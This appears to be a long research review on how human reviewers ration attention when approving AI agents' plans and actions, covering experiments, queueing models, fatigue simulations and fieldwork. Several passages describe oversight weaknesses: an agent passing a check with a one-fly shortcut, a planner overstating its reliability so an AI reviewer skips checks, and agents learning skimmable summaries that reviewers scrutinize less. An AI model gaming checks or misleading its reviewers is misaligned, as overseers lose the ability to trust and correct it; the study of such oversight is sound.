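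In the last row, participants who looked at the screens did no better on average than if they had always answered "47" without looking. They caught about half of the rare screens but wrongly rejected 9% of the common ones, and the two effects canceled out. This is partly because both kinds of mistake carried the same penalty. If the penalty for missing a rare screen had been ten times that for a false alarm, catching half of the rare screens would have been well worth the effort.

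The theory also predicts which people should stop looking. Suppose someone who answers "47" is right 70% of the time when both answers are equally likely. They should keep looking when the chance of 47 is 60%, and always answer "47" when it is 75%. Only 27% to 35% of the people who should have stopped looking always gave the likelier answer, compared with 0% to 13% of those who should have kept looking. The difference is in the predicted direction, but most people who should have stopped still sometimes gave the other answer, either because they were still looking or because they were guessing.

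People who should have kept looking followed the theory more closely. The theory predicts that their confidence in each answer will stay the same when the prior changes, which is the pattern of two fixed limits described earlier. Dean and Neligh found a significant difference in only one of six comparisons.

### Choosing what to look for

A new option can make people look at something they would otherwise have ignored. In another experiment, 28 people could take a safe 50 points or choose option B, which gave slightly more than 50 in one state and less in the other. They had little to gain from finding out the state, and many took the safe points. Dean and Neligh then added option C, which gave 100 points in the state where B was worse and nothing in the other. This made it worthwhile to find out the state, and people who found that C would give nothing often chose B. In that state, B's share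 of choices rose from 28% to 56%.

If people's perception didn't depend on the options, adding C could not have made them choose B more often. Only seven people saw each version of B's payoffs, but the overall effect was statistically significant. Similarly, letting reviewers amend AI plans may change how often they approve or reject them, because the new option gives reviewers a reason to read.

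People also seem able to pick a suitable report when they have a choice. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Novak and co-authors in which participants could take a safe action or a risky one whose payoff could be low, medium or high. Participants chose between a report that was good at identifying the low payoff and one that was better at identifying the high payoff. When the safe action paid less than the medium payoff, they tended to choose the first report, because only a low payoff would make them avoid the risk. When the safe action paid more than the medium payoff, they tended to choose the second. Similarly, a reviewer who would approve an average plan should want a summary that identifies the terrible ones.

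Incentives can distort what information people look for. Dean and Neligh cite a 2017 experiment by Sandro Ambuehl in which people could learn about a transaction's consequences before deciding whether to take part. Higher payments for taking part led them to look for information in favor of doing so. They then wrongly took part more often and wrongly refused less often, by more than the payment alone would explain. A company that pays reviewers for each plan they approve could therefore change what they look for as well as how readily they approve.

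When a planner wants approval, the reviewer also has to work out what the planner knows. Spurlino studied pairs of people who could each examine a screen of red and blue balls before accepting or rejecting a deal. The deal looked good to both at first but was bound to be bad for one of them. Players tended to act as if they were deciding alone, and Spurlino points to the difficulty of predicting what an opponent knows. This is a reason to be cautious about models of strategic planners, which usually assume that the reviewer works out the planner's strategy perfectly.

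### Do people know what a better summary is worth?

A person could divide attention well within a task and still misjudge tools that make the task easier. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2022) tested for such misjudgments in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, using a reminder service, a planning tool and simpler versions of a puzzle.

The price people will pay for such a tool can understate its usefulness. Someone might refuse a useful reminder, for example, because they hate getting email. Bronchetti and colleagues therefore looked at how the price people would pay changed with the stakes. If reminders raise the chance of earning a bonus by 29 percentage points, each extra dollar of bonus should make them worth about 29 cents more. The annoyance of the emails stays the same as the bonus grows, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

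In the reminder experiment, 2,306 people could earn between $3 and $12 by completing a survey that would open between two days and six weeks later. They said how much they would pay for three reminder emails. In the puzzle experiment, 1,465 people had to say whether more of a hundred sums, such as 10 + 12 = 23, were right or wrong. Either 60 or 40 of the sums were right. They could pay for an easier version, with only ten sums or with a split of 95 to 5.

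| Tool | Increase in success rate | Expected rise in price per extra dollar at stake | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders, $3 or $4 bonus | 29 points | $0.29 | $0.07 |
| Reminders, $11 or $12 bonus | 16 points | $0.16 | $0.02 |
| Ten sums instead of a hundred | 19 points | $0.19 | $0.10, later $0.03 |
| Lopsided split of sums | 26 points | $0.26 | −$0.01, later $0.03 |

The actual figures are all too low, and some are indistinguishable from zero. Overall, participants underestimated the effect of reminders by 84%. In an experiment with 1,373 students and alumni of an online coding course, participants also seemed to undervalue the planning tool, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out that they valued it correctly.

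Experience didn't help. Participants valued the shorter puzzle even less in the second round (the "later" figures), after they had tried both the hard and the easy versions. The drop was concentrated among people who learned that they had done at least as well on the long version. They seem to have given too much weight to a few lucky results.

The shorter puzzle is the closest of these tools to a plan summary, although ten sums replaced a hundred and participants didn't have to worry about what the short version left out. The results suggest that a company deciding how much to spend on summaries should compare reviewers' verdicts with and without them, rather than ask reviewers what summaries are worth. This is especially important for high-stakes plans, where undervaluing summaries does the most harm.

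Telling people that help is coming can also change how much they read. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* describes an experiment in which some participants knew they would receive free information later. Compared with participants who weren't promised it, they acquired more information themselves beforehand when one state was much more likely than the other, but less when the states were equally likely.

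This can be rational, as in the earlier example where, at a 1% flaw rate, two summaries could change the verdict only together. A reviewer who knows they will get the second summary without any effort has a reason to read the first. If the flaw rate were close to the approval threshold, the second summary would provide much of the benefit by itself. Since most AI plans are probably sound, telling reviewers that an automated check will follow could make them read more, unless the check is so accurate that it settles the verdict.

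### Employers and landlords

*Attention Discrimination* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2016) reports the field experiment closest to document review. The researchers answered real advertisements for jobs and rental apartments with emails from fictitious applicants, whose names suggested that they belonged to either the majority or a minority. As Maćkowiak and colleagues describe the design, each email to an employer linked to a resume, and each email to a landlord linked to the applicant's personal website. The researchers could see whether the recipient opened the link, how much they looked at and whether they then responded favorably.

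Rational inattention predicts that employers will read less about minority applicants and landlords will read more, because most employers reject most applicants, while many landlords would accept almost anyone suitable. A simple account of prejudice might instead predict that both would read less.

Suppose that employers and landlords both believe, rightly or wrongly, that 60% of majority applicants and 40% of minority applicants are good. An employer gains 1 from a good hire and loses 4 from a bad one, so they would reject both groups without reading their applications. Reading an application helps the employer only if it reveals a good applicant, so a perfect check is worth 0.6 for a majority applicant and 0.4 for a minority one. A landlord with an empty apartment gains 4 from a good tenant and loses 1 from a bad one, so they would accept both groups without reading. Reading helps the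 landlord only if it reveals a bad applicant, so a perfect check is worth 0.4 for a majority applicant and 0.6 for a minority one.

If a check costs 0.5, the employer reads only about majority applicants and the landlord reads only about minority applicants. The employer then hires 60% of majority applicants and no minority applicants. The landlord accepts every majority applicant and 40% of minority applicants. Without reading, the employer would reject everyone and the landlord would accept everyone, so in both cases the reading puts minority applicants at a disadvantage.

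The data matched the prediction. Minority names led employers in both countries studied to put less effort into inspecting resumes, and led landlords to acquire more information. In an earlier version of the paper, Bartoš and colleagues (2014) also found that employers put less effort into the resumes of unemployed applicants. This is impressive support for the theory because the participants didn't know they were in an experiment and were making decisions that mattered to them.

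The test is imperfect because the researchers assigned names at random but couldn't randomly assign people to a selective or a lenient market. Employers and landlords differ in other ways, and a resume is a different kind of document from a personal website. Opening a link also doesn't show how carefully someone read the page.

A reviewer who approves most AI plans is in the landlord's position, and should read more of a distrusted planner's work. A security team that grants one request in fifty is more like the employer, and may reject a distrusted planner's requests without opening them. The team then has no way to find out if the planner has improved. By contrast, a reviewer who approves plans without reading them will learn about some of the flaws when the plans go wrong.

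Other field evidence fits the theory less well. Maćkowiak and colleagues cite a study of investors who logged in to their accounts less often after the stock market had fallen. The falls didn't make the information less useful, so the investors may have been avoiding bad news. A reviewer who has already promised a migration date might avoid a test log for the same reason.

### Showing people what they don't already know

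*The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how much useful information a person has that an AI system isn't using, or the reverse. The paper starts from the finding, in a 2024 review of many experiments, that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, even though each often has information the other lacks.

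Their measure treats a person's past decisions, D, as a signal. Let R be the highest average payoff that a perfect Bayesian could achieve after seeing a given set of signals. The value that a new signal V adds to the person's decisions is then

R(D and V) − R(D).

They call this the *agent-complementary information value*. It is small if V contains little information about the state, or if the person's decisions already reflect that information.

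In the database example, a reviewer who rejects every plan with the gap in its one-page summary has a decision quality of 7.55. The automated test, which catches 60% of fatal flaws, is worth 3.0 to someone who knows nothing else. But this reviewer already rejects most flawed plans. Out of a thousand plans, they approve 10 flawed ones. If the test's misses are unrelated to the gap, it catches 6 of these, which raises decision quality by only 0.60, to 8.15. A different test that caught just 20% of fatal flaws, but exactly the ones the summary fails to reveal, would add 1.0, so a company that chose between the tests by overall accuracy would choose the less useful one.

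In the experiment, 421 people in the United States estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI prediction. They got $3 plus a bonus of up to $3, which shrank as their errors grew. Participants saw six facts about each house, but the researchers disguised two of them by hiding what they measured and changing the scale. One AI model used all six facts, with noise added to limit its accuracy. The other used only the four that people could understand. The models were about equally accurate, but the first model's predictions contained more information that people couldn't work out for themselves.

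The first model helped more, as the measure predicted. It reduced the average error by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 5.7 for the second. The gap is small, but an ordinary accuracy test would have ranked the two models about equal.

Guo and colleagues also tested explanations. A standard method called SHAP shows how much each fact pushed the AI's prediction up or down. Their own method, ILIV-SHAP, shows how much each fact contributed to the part of the prediction that people's own estimates were missing. For the model with more to offer, the results were:

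| Explanation shown with the prediction | Reduction in average error |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5 points |
| SHAP | 5.2 points |
| SHAP and ILIV-SHAP | 7.1 points |

The standard explanation, SHAP, did worse than no explanation, plausibly because it drew attention to facts that people had already taken into account. Adding the new explanation brought results to only 0.6 points above those with no explanation, and the margins of error overlap. An AI planner that explains its main reasons for a plan could have the same effect as SHAP, since the reviewer may have thought of those reasons anyway.

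People who see an AI system's answer don't necessarily use more of the evidence behind it. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which people judged whether videos were deepfakes (convincing AI-made forgeries). AI predictions made people more accurate, but they could still have improved their judgments by using the videos' features better, by about as much as they could have without the predictions. People seem to have adopted some of the AI's conclusions without getting better at using the evidence in the videos.

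To build such explanations for plans, a company would need records of its reviewers' verdicts and of which plans turned out to be flawed. In the house-price experiment, the explanations were based on other people's earlier estimates, so they pointed to what a typical person misses. A reviewer who misses different things would need explanations based on their own past verdicts, but few reviewers will have judged enough flawed plans to make that possible.

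## Simulations and systems that ration human attention

In 2026, several groups of researchers turned these theories into rules that software can follow. Some rules determine what a person should examine, and others determine when to interrupt that person. The researchers tested the rules mostly on old records, simulated people or other AI systems. None of the tests involved a person approving or rejecting a long plan.

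### Which parts a person should examine

Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, applied the idea to peer review of papers submitted to a conference. They divided a review into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and whether the evidence supports the claims. A language model scores every aspect, a person judges only a few, and a statistical model combines the two to predict the average score the paper's reviewers gave.

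Let H be the person's score for an aspect, and let H⊥ be the part of H that the AI scores can't predict. Let β be the change in the paper's predicted overall score when H⊥ rises by one unit. If the person judges a single aspect, it should be the one with the highest value of

β² · Var(H⊥),

which is how much the person's judgment reduces the squared error of the prediction. For a set S of several aspects, the formula becomes

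R(S) = βᵀ Var(H⊥) β,

where β is a list of coefficients and Var(H⊥) includes the overlap between aspects.

Suppose β is 3 for originality and 4 for clarity, and the unexplained variance is 0.04 for originality and 0.005 for clarity. Asking about originality reduces the squared error by 0.36, compared with 0.08 for clarity. The person should therefore judge originality, even though a one-unit surprise about clarity would matter more. If the AI system always scores clarity 0.2 too high, the statistical model corrects for it.

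Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. With GPT-5-mini as the AI system, the results were:

| Information used to predict a paper's score | Average error, on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini's own overall score | 1.87 |
| GPT-5-mini's scores for the ten aspects | 0.70 |
| Human judgments of all ten aspects | 0.481 |
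| GPT-5-mini's aspect scores and three human judgments | 0.475 |

On its own, GPT-5-mini would have accepted 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference rejected. Combining its aspect scores with 30% of the human judgments worked as well as using all the human judgments alone. With two other AI models, using three human judgments came within 0.013 points of using the full set.

The rule chose the same three aspects for every paper: evidence for the claims, originality and significance. A fixed list would therefore have worked just as well, but finding the right list wasn't easy. Choosing aspects by β alone was significantly worse than choosing at random in 11 of 18 comparisons. Sending people to the aspects where the AI system and the reviewers seemed likely to disagree did worse than the rule.

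Tan and colleagues simulated this process using old reviews. A language model extracted the human judgments from the reviews, and the method had to predict the scores in those same reviews. They therefore also took the judgments from one review and predicted the other reviewers' scores. In that test, adding three judgments to the AI scores gave 89% to 95% of the improvement from adding all ten, compared with 94% to 98% when the judgments and scores came from the same reviews. They make no claim about hours saved, since a person has to read most of a paper before judging even one aspect of it.

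The rule never chose ethics because fewer than 4% of reviews discussed it, so the human score for ethics hardly varied. The rule could miss a fatal flaw that occurs in 1% of plans for the same reason, since 300 past reviews would contain only about three examples. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always examine such topics, which takes one extra judgment per paper. They also recommend full reviews of a random sample, to catch errors in the parts that people would otherwise skip.

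### When an agent should interrupt

An agent can also use up a person's attention before it has a plan to submit, by asking what they want. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have the agent calculate the net value of each question it could ask:

net value = expected payoff after the answer − expected payoff of acting now − c,

where c is the cost to the person of answering. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive one.

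The Mission Control displays relied on a tested model of the engine, but here a language model supplies the probabilities. It estimates how likely each possible goal is, predicts how a person with each goal would answer a multiple-choice question, and revises its estimates for each answer.

This rule accounts for the stakes. Suppose an agent is 90% sure what the person wants, and one question would settle it. The question is worth 0.1 if the right action is worth 1, and 1.0 if the right action is worth 10. If c is 0.5, the agent should ask only in the second case. An agent that asks whenever its confidence is below 95% would ask in both cases.

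Dong and colleagues tried the rule on guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, recommending a flight and shopping online. In 18 of 20 conditions, it matched or beat the best alternative, even after they had tuned the alternatives to each task. Here are the average scores for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a mixture of animals (worth 1) and diseases (worth 10):

| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative |
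|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

Dong and colleagues describe their largest gain, 1.36 points, as coming from a high-cost setting, but the rule lost at the two highest costs in this table. In the last row, the best alternative was to ask nothing. If the model's probabilities were right, the rule couldn't do worse on average than asking nothing, because it asks only when the expected gain exceeds the cost. The model probably overestimated how much its questions would help. Its probabilities were also less accurate for diseases than for animals, and diseases had the higher stakes.

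Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested a simpler rule, which limits the agent to a fixed number of optional questions per task. They measured the burden on the user as

Σ [1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)],

where an AI judge scores each question's readability r out of 20 and its value v out of 10. A clear, necessary question costs 1 unit, and a confusing, pointless one costs 3. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Leaving out ties, they found the one with the higher cost more tiring 75% of the time.

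The main test used eight models and 382 customer-service and shopping tasks, with another AI model playing the customer. Without a limit, the agents averaged 49.4 points out of 100 for completing tasks.

| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Points lost | Share of the gain from asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |

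The agents kept 86% to 94% of their points, but they would have earned many of those without asking anything, so the last column is a fairer measure of what they lost because of the limit.

A limit doesn't help the agent choose good questions, so Zhang and colleagues had the same model check each proposed question against a record of what the customer had already said. This reduced attention use by another 13%, while the average score fell from 44.7 to 43.9. At the same level of attention use, the model did slightly worse when it checked its questions without the record than when it didn't check them.

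They also combined the limit with their own version of Dong and colleagues' rule, and the agents scored 4.5 points lower than with the limit alone. In an earlier run without the limit, the rule's estimates of the value of the questions it approved did not correlate with the judge's scores.

These results conflict with Dong and colleagues' findings, but Zhang and colleagues tested a different version of the rule. Their version measured how much a question would raise the probability of the most likely interpretation and ignored payoffs, so it was closer to a measure of uncertainty than to the value of information. They tested it under the limit with only three models and one threshold, and they caution that this doesn't evaluate the original method in its original setting.

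### Several agents and one person

A question that is worth asking on its own can still be a poor use of a busy person's time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, each missing a fact. In each period, an agent can search its records for the fact or do other work, and it can also have a question waiting for the person. In each period, the person is available with probability a and answers at most one question.

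Let p be the initial chance that the records contain the fact, and α the chance that a search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ).

Suppose an agent has already asked and has no other work. While the person is away, it should keep searching as long as

q(k) · (η + w/a) > c,

where η is the cost of the person's answer, w is the cost of each period of delay and c is the cost of a search. A successful search saves the answer and an average wait of 1/a periods. If w and η are 1, a is 0.5, c is 0.1, p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the agent should give up after five failures.

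An agent with other work to do may need to ask sooner, because it can keep working while it waits for an answer, whereas searching would take time away from that work. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses human attention.

The order in which the person should answer also depends on everything that is waiting. Wang and colleagues give an example with three tasks and a person who is always available:

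| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that the records contain the fact |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only agents A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, for a total expected loss of 6.10 compared with 6.14 for answering B first. If C is waiting too, the person should answer B first, for a loss of 7.36 compared with 7.65. A will probably find its own answer while the person deals with B, which leaves the person free for C. No method that scores each question separately can always give the right order, because whether A or B should go first depends on whether C is waiting.

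An exact solution quickly becomes impractical as tasks are added, so Wang and colleagues approximate the total cost from single tasks and pairs:

V ≈ Σ Vᵢ + Σ (Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ).

Vᵢ is the lowest expected cost of task i when no other task needs the person, and Vᵢⱼ is the lowest cost of tasks i and j together when they share the person. The second sum is the extra cost of sharing. If two tasks both need the person and have no other work left, that extra cost is the smaller delay cost divided by a. For delay costs of 4 and 1 and a person available half the time (a = 0.5), it is 2.

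In 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, this policy's cost averaged 0.07% above the optimum and never exceeded it by more than 1.87%. Its cost was 18% lower than that of always asking the most urgent question and 29% lower than that of searching once before asking. Leaving out the price of sharing made little difference in these small groups, but including it cut the cost by about 12% in simulations with 48 tasks.

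Wang and colleagues also had AI agents choose suppliers for purchases, with a script playing the person. Including the price of sharing saved 11% on average when the person was available a quarter of the time and searching was expensive. That figure comes from just ten groups of tasks, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points.

A plan awaiting approval is like task C, because an agent can't find a verdict in its records. If every task in the queue is like this and the agents have no other work, the person should start with the one that has the highest delay cost. The model assumes that every answer takes one period, but plans differ in length, so a reviewer would do better to rank them by delay cost per minute of reading.

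### How much to send for review

A company also has to decide which of an agent's actions should wait for a person's approval. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) gives each action a risk score and sends those at or above a threshold to a reviewer. Turan tested this on 125 actions by coding agents, such as installing a package or deleting a folder, and deliberately included many hard cases. Turan labeled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and a language model scored the rest.

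The reviewer was a formula. After n actions, the chance of catching a dangerous one is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, n − C)).

With C = 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions and then gets two percentage points worse with each additional action. From the 65th action onward, they catch one dangerous action in five.

| Actions the reviewer can handle before tiring (C) | Best share to send for review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the reviewer sees everything |
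|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Simulated safety first rises and then falls as the reviewer gets more actions to check, because dangerous actions go ahead unread when the reviewer sees too few, and checking too many safe ones leaves too little attention for the dangerous ones. Turan says that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people.

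The labels are also open to dispute. Turan had a language model label the actions while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules. The three agreed moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one 87.

The result also depends on Turan's reviewer not checking the riskiest actions first. If they did, extra low-risk actions would come last and couldn't distract from the others, so sending everything would do no harm in this model. A reviewer with a stack of plans from overnight could sort them this way, but one supervising an agent that pauses after each command has to review the actions as they come.

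Even a reviewer who never tires may have good reason to check less on a busy day. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show why with a mathematical model of tasks waiting for a team's attention. Suppose warning signs in a draft suggest that it has an error with probability π. Checking it for r hours lowers that probability to πe^(−κr), the same detection curve as in Lijo's model. If an hour of checking costs θ and an escaped error costs K, the reviewer should again check only drafts above a threshold, here a risk of

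π* = θ/(κK),

and spend (1/κ) ln(π/π*) hours on each of them.

What sets this model apart from Lijo's is that θ depends on the queue, because time spent on one draft delays all the others. Suppose λ tasks arrive per hour, each needing τ hours of attention on average, and the team can supply one hour of attention per hour. Then

θ = c_w λ³q / (2(1 − λτ)²),

where q is the average squared time per task and c_w is the cost of keeping one task waiting for an hour. The product λτ is the share of the time that the team is busy. As it approaches 1, θ grows without limit.

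In one example, risky drafts become more common. Checking and repairs then take more time, the queue grows, and the threshold for checking a draft rises from a 10.6% chance of an error to 32.9%. As a result, a draft with a 30% chance of an error goes from getting about 31 minutes of checking to getting none.

Bartolucci and Vivo call this response troubling because scrutiny falls just when more drafts need it. The response is right only for the payoffs they assumed, where a missed error is as bad as keeping one task waiting for four hours. If an error could mean losing the customer database, the threshold should be much lower.

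They also show that AI drafts can lengthen a queue while saving time on the average task. Suppose a task takes one hour by hand. With AI, every task takes half an hour to check, and 15% later need more than two hours of repairs, so the average is 51 minutes per task. The few long tasks delay everything behind them, so tasks wait longer with AI unless the team would be busy more than about 76% of the time working by hand.

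Fatigue and congestion both reduce checking on a busy day, but they need different remedies. A break might restore a tired reviewer's accuracy, but it would lengthen the queue.

### How an AI reviewer spends its checks

A company might hand some of the checking to another AI system. Lijo tested the model of checking described earlier on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reviewed short briefs containing nine figures from three companies' financial filings. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up lines in the filings, and it was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and a missed error as 600.

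When Lijo fixed the number of lookups, the reviewer caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The early lookups were therefore worth the most, which matches the assumption in search theory.

In another test, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate and let it choose how much to check. The theory predicts that checking will increase gradually with the logarithm of the error rate. The average number of lookups did increase by about 2.2 each time the error rate rose by a factor of 2.7, but in 96% of reviews the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked every figure in just over half of them, and at 10% and above it checked every figure in all of them.

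Nine lookups cost 27 minutes, so checking everything is better than checking nothing when the error rate is above 27/600, or 4.5%. The reviewer switched at about that point and seldom considered anything in between. At an error rate of 5%, checking nothing has an expected cost of 30 minutes, but a single lookup reduces the total to

3 + 0.05 × 0.68 × 600 = 23.4 minutes,

which is also less than the 27 minutes for a full check.

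The theory also predicts that a constant share of drafts will go out with an error whenever the reviewer checks. At error rates of 10% and above, no drafts went out with an error, because nine lookups were enough to check every figure. A forty-page plan has no such list of figures to check, so the prediction may fit it better.

### Where the estimates come from

All of these rules except the question limit need probabilities and stakes, and they get them from different places:

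| Source | Probabilities | Stakes | Does the person tire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Statistics from past reviews | Past reviewers' scores | No |
| Dong and colleagues | A language model | Set by the researchers | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | None needed for the limit | None needed for the limit | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Assumed to be known | Set by the researchers | No |
| Turan | Risk scores from rules and a language model | Set by the author | Yes |
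| Bartolucci and Vivo | The reviewer's own judgment | Set by the researchers | No |
| Lijo | Stated in the reviewer's instructions | Stated in the reviewer's instructions | No, the reviewer is an AI system |

Some rules tolerate bad estimates much better than others. Wang and colleagues gave their policy wrong values for how often the person was available and how likely searches were to succeed. Its average cost stayed within 0.74% of the optimum, but in one group of tasks the cost was 10.3% above the optimum. The policy did worst when the person's availability was underestimated, and a policy that ignored the price of sharing did better on average in that case.

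In Turan's simulation, the best share of actions to review rises only from 64% to 72% as the reviewer's capacity increases from 10 to 50. A company could therefore misjudge how quickly its reviewers tire and still choose roughly the right share. But it would badly misjudge the safety of the result, because the share of dangerous actions missed falls from 56% to 22% over the same range.

The AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment was much more sensitive. When Lijo told it the error rate was 3% but the true rate was 30%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. No briefs went out with a wrong figure when the reviewer knew the true rate. Understating the error rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors.

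Warning the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the figure unverified and then checked nothing. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the figure, so the false rate affected how much it checked but not how well it judged what it found. A planner that exaggerates its own reliability could have the same effect, which is a good reason to take the error rate from audits instead.

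With no information about the error rate, the reviewer checked every figure in all 20 briefs it saw and found nothing to correct. The drafting model, Claude Haiku 5.5, had made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs. Its error rate was therefore below 2.1% with 95% confidence, so at these stakes the company could have skipped the full check, though it could have learned this only by auditing the briefs.

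A fixed limit on questions doesn't rely on probability estimates, so errors in them can't affect it, but it treats every task alike. Zhang and colleagues found that the best limit varied by model. At one assumed penalty for using attention, the best limit was two or three questions for the three models that gained the most from each unit of attention, and one question for the other five.

Only Turan's result depends on human fatigue. When the reviewer never tired, sending nearly everything for review had the lowest expected cost. The person in Wang and colleagues' model answers the fiftieth question as accurately as the first. If accuracy fell with each answer, every unnecessary question would also make later answers less accurate, so agents would have more reason to search for themselves.

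Turan proposes measuring the fatigue curve with real reviewers. A company could do this by planting known flaws in plans and comparing how many its reviewers catch early and late in a session. Yin and colleagues suggest planting such flaws to keep reviewers motivated.

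## What records and interviews show about reviewers at work

Reviewers at work usually don't know the chance of a flaw, and often nobody tells them whether their verdict was right. The evidence on people who oversee AI agents is recent and thin. Records on patent examiners, programmers and tennis umpires go back further, and their mistakes are easier to count. In each case, the question is whether people focus on what could change the verdict.

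### People who use AI agents

For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools about times when they had accepted an AI system's work without checking it properly. The users said they checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were in a hurry. Repeated success also made them check less, and one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

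The theory predicts all of these responses, since a run of good results lowers the estimated chance of a flaw. Some of the users had chosen not to check unimportant work, which may be a good use of their attention. Others realized only later that they had stopped checking, for example when an AI system cited an article that didn't exist.

Some users also didn't follow the content even when they exchanged many messages with an agent. They replied only "yes", "no" or "fix this", and cared only whether the final result worked. The number of messages or approvals is therefore a poor measure of how much someone has read.

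Dissanayake and colleagues then ran an experiment with 36 people who knew some Python, a programming language. Each of them did six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible test, and in two it passed the test but had a hidden defect. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. Here is how far people got with the 71 hidden defects for which there was a result:

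| What people did | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a canceled charge would still pass, but one with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the defect, because the total should be zero.

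People fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. They were no more likely to make extra checks in the second half, but much more likely to recognize a defect.

It is hard to say whether participants should have checked more. One said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to deserve much effort. But someone who sensibly skips a check should still know they might be wrong, and in 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Such high confidence looks more like misjudgment than a careful decision to save effort.

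Their trust also seemed to recover too quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct result came in between. Suppose a reviewer thinks an agent's flaw rate is equally likely to be 5% or 50%. Seeing a failure raises the expected flaw rate from 27.5% to about 46%, and one success after that lowers it only to about 43%, so a single success is a poor reason to relax. However, the 11 tasks came from six people, so the difference may be much smaller than it looks.

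### Right answer, wrong method

Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well AI agents do routine scientific work. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies, but it used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent at first seemed to have succeeded. The team discovered the shortcut only when they looked at how the agent had worked.

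That discovery doesn't matter if the laboratory only needs this one number, because the shortcut did no harm. But if the laboratory plans to use the same analysis on other flies, the next result could easily be wrong. Detail is more valuable when a decision will be repeated, as with the template for ten database migrations.

The lead researcher had a quick check for another task, in which the agent had to work out when a fly's legs were on the ground. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the lines showing their positions on a graph should alternate too. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. Looking at the graph can save a lot of reading, but it can't catch every error. Python counts from zero, while MATLAB, another programming language, counts from one. An agent that overlooks this can attach every label to the wrong video frame and still produce a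 plausible graph.

Passi and Singh argue that reviewers need to know what an agent can do, see what it is doing, control it and step in on time. In their view, developers tend to concentrate on helping reviewers step in, with pause buttons and approval prompts. But an approval prompt doesn't tell the reviewer which verdict is right, and the full record isn't much help if it takes too long to read. In one example they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, containing 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

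This was fieldwork with a team that specializes in testing agents. It helps explain how errors escape notice, but it can't show how often ordinary reviewers miss them.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention. They also do less of the underlying work, so they gradually lose the skills they need to judge it. If developers train agents on these approvals, the agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that reviewers scrutinize even less. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation.

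If they are right, the attention cost λ isn't fixed. A reviewer who is out of practice needs more effort to reach the same certainty, so λ rises and it makes sense to read even less. The models in earlier sections leave this out. Reading a plan that is almost certainly sound might be worthwhile as practice, even if it has no value for the verdict on that plan.

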